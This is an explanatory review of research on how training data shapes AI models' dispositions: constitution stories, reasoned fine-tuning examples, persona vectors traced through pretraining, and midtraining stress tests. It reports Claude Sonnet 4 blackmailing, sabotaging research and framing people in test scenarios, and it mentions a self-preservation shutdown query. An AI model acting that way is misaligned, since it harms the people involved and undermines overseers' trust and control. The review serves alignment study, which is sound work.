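They now think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. One piece of evidence comes from a test in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, but it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The result fits the idea that safety training tied good behavior to a character called Claude and that other names bring out expectations the model learned earlier, though it doesn't show where those expectations came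 from.

The team then tried to change the expectations by training a base model, which has had no post-training, on 14 million tokens of fiction. The stories were about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, and were not about blackmail or similar temptations. After both models received the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories.

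A much larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories depicted difficult but ordinary conversations.

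Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 public-domain stories, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind AI companion. These helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that stories devote many tokens to plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from a pleasant companion to a decision about power. Anthropic's better results with stories could be due to its more capable models, to its stories often narrating why the AI made its decisions, or to the different tests.

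### Reasons compared with examples

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
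| Similar situations, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on near-copies of the test helped surprisingly little when the responses merely showed the AI doing the right thing. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the team generated them with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The advice data is less similar to the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, but training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about 1/28 of the tokens.

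"Reasons" may not be the only difference between these datasets, since the responses also differed in general quality. Quality had a large effect in another comparison. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. With the same dilemmas but without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

### What the blackmail experiments leave open

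The experiments showed that a different name, stories, constitution documents and reasoned examples each changed how often Claude misbehaved. The team only infers that Claude had fallen back on its pretraining. It supports this inference with a reinforcement learning run in which misbehavior declined even in a model without the special documents, which suggests that rewards did not cause the misbehavior. But that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is poor evidence about whether training for other skills had contributed to the blackmail.

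Kutasov and colleagues go further and write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction stories, many of which depict badly behaved AIs. They did not trace the blackmail to any documents or repeat the pretraining without science fiction. Even if the behavior came from pretraining, it could also have come from other sources, such as thrillers in which people blackmail each other. For the 2023 shutdown query, the second most influential document was about a man dying of thirst.

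Public accounts were often less careful. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing the behavior primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company had "traced" the behavior to science fiction. In October 2026, the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

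### When dispositions form

If pretraining supplies a model's expectations about AI, it matters whether they form early, from text found everywhere, or later, from particular documents. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. To find a direction for "evil", they had each version continue texts about a character described in the prompt as either malicious or harmless, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless character from those for the malicious one. They added this direction to the model's activations while it wrote about neutral situations, and measured how much more evil the text became.

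This worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier versions of the model could not write coherent text that clearly showed the trait, so the direction may have formed sooner. The traits developed at different speeds. The effect for evil reached its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humor had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished assistant, although the cosine similarity between the earliest directions and the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean they were identical.

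The early start is indirect evidence about concentration. If the direction for evil depended on 1,000 particular documents scattered at random through the training data, the first 0.22% of the data would contain only about two of them. At least the early form of the direction must therefore come from text common enough to appear in any small part of the data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not identify that text or determine which parts of the data shape the directions. A model can also represent cruelty so that it can predict what a villain will say, without being inclined to cruelty as an assistant.

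In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested timing by inserting short comments into 51.4 million documents, about 10% of their pretraining data. Each comment is a first-person judgment of the preceding text, based on a constitution. Before each comment is a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies. The comments average 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training data.

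One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only at the end. After identical fine-tuning, the team gave both models moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model with early comments chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. The model with late comments did no better than one that had never trained on them. With smaller models and a fifth of the data, the gap was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into harmful replies.

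These results seem to conflict with the strong effect of late documents that Tice and colleagues found. The difference may arise because those late documents described almost the same choices as the test questions. A model might learn specific choices quickly at any point in training but need longer exposure to apply the underlying values elsewhere. Tice and colleagues also used about ten times as many documents in the early condition as in the late one, so only Minder and colleagues compared early and late training on the same amount of text.

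### One voice or many

Minder and colleagues use "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. They describe a version of Anthropic's persona selection model in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, not from a single character learned in pretraining. In this version, the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

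Their experiment shows that an assistant can inherit values from a voice in its pretraining data. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that would normally lead it to cite that article. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the missing articles, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model trained without comments never cited them.

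The early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only if the fine-tuning examples used the same reflective voice. In related work at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on constitution documents gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can thus learn a character in detail without fully adopting it.

None of this tests whether ordinary assistants get their character from many different sources. Minder and colleagues created one consistent voice and repeated it 51.4 million times, whereas ordinary training data contains many voices. Moskvoretskii and colleagues offer a hint that traits combine different kinds of text. They extracted the direction for evil separately from descriptions, dialogue and narration, and each version made the model's text more evil in all three formats, though one of these effects was too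 weak to rule out chance. The model therefore seems to represent evil in much the same way across formats, as one would expect if many kinds of writers had contributed.

### Why a small addition does not reveal a small source

The experiment shows that adding 14 million tokens of stories is enough to reduce blackmail, but the original source of the behavior could still be large and diffuse rather than a similarly small set of stories.

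An invented example shows why. Suppose a million ordinary texts each raise the log-odds of blackmail by 0.000002, for a total of 2 if their effects add. A developer then adds 20,000 stories about honest AIs, each of which lowers the log-odds by 0.0001. Together the stories lower the log-odds by 2, which cancels the effect of fifty times as many ordinary texts. Each story has a larger effect because it is about how an AI should behave, while the ordinary texts touch on the subject only in passing.

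The same pattern appears in a case where researchers know the original source. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is with a fictional task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

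The team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which profit won, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The replacements had so much effect because all the other examples fitted both motives, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted them. These 164 examples reversed a preference that had come from 190 million tokens of documents, so their number is a poor guide to how much data produced it.

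The model also still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so the documents continued to influence its stated values even though they no longer determined its choices.

How much text it takes to shift a behavior depends on what the text contains and when the model trains on it. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter worked less well for rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. For two such rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. With the same number of tokens, documents that described the rules without showing an AI following them produced a smaller gain. The number of tokens in an effective intervention is therefore a poor measure of how much text that intervention needs, and a worse one of how much text originally produced the behavior. Influence scores for fine-tuning data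 don't solve this problem because they can't show how different types of examples interact, a limitation that Paulo and colleagues note in their own scores.

To find the original source of a behavior, researchers have to vary the pretraining text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, using artificial tasks and small models. For tasks that were harder to learn, fine-tuning on narrow misaligned examples seemed to cause broad misalignment only if pretraining had included misaligned examples. The researchers consider a full version of this experiment with natural language too expensive, because each share of misaligned text requires training a new model from scratch.

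The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained is the closest equivalent for natural text. Removing 46.5 billion tokens lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so ordinary text about AI probably contributes to them. But the filter removed much more than stories about dangerous machines, including technical articles on machine learning and news about the ethics of military robots. The filtered model may have learned too little about AI to form clear expectations of it. The 14-point drop is the combined effect of removing all this text. It could come from a few thousand vivid stories or from millions of passing remarks, and finding out which would require further removals.
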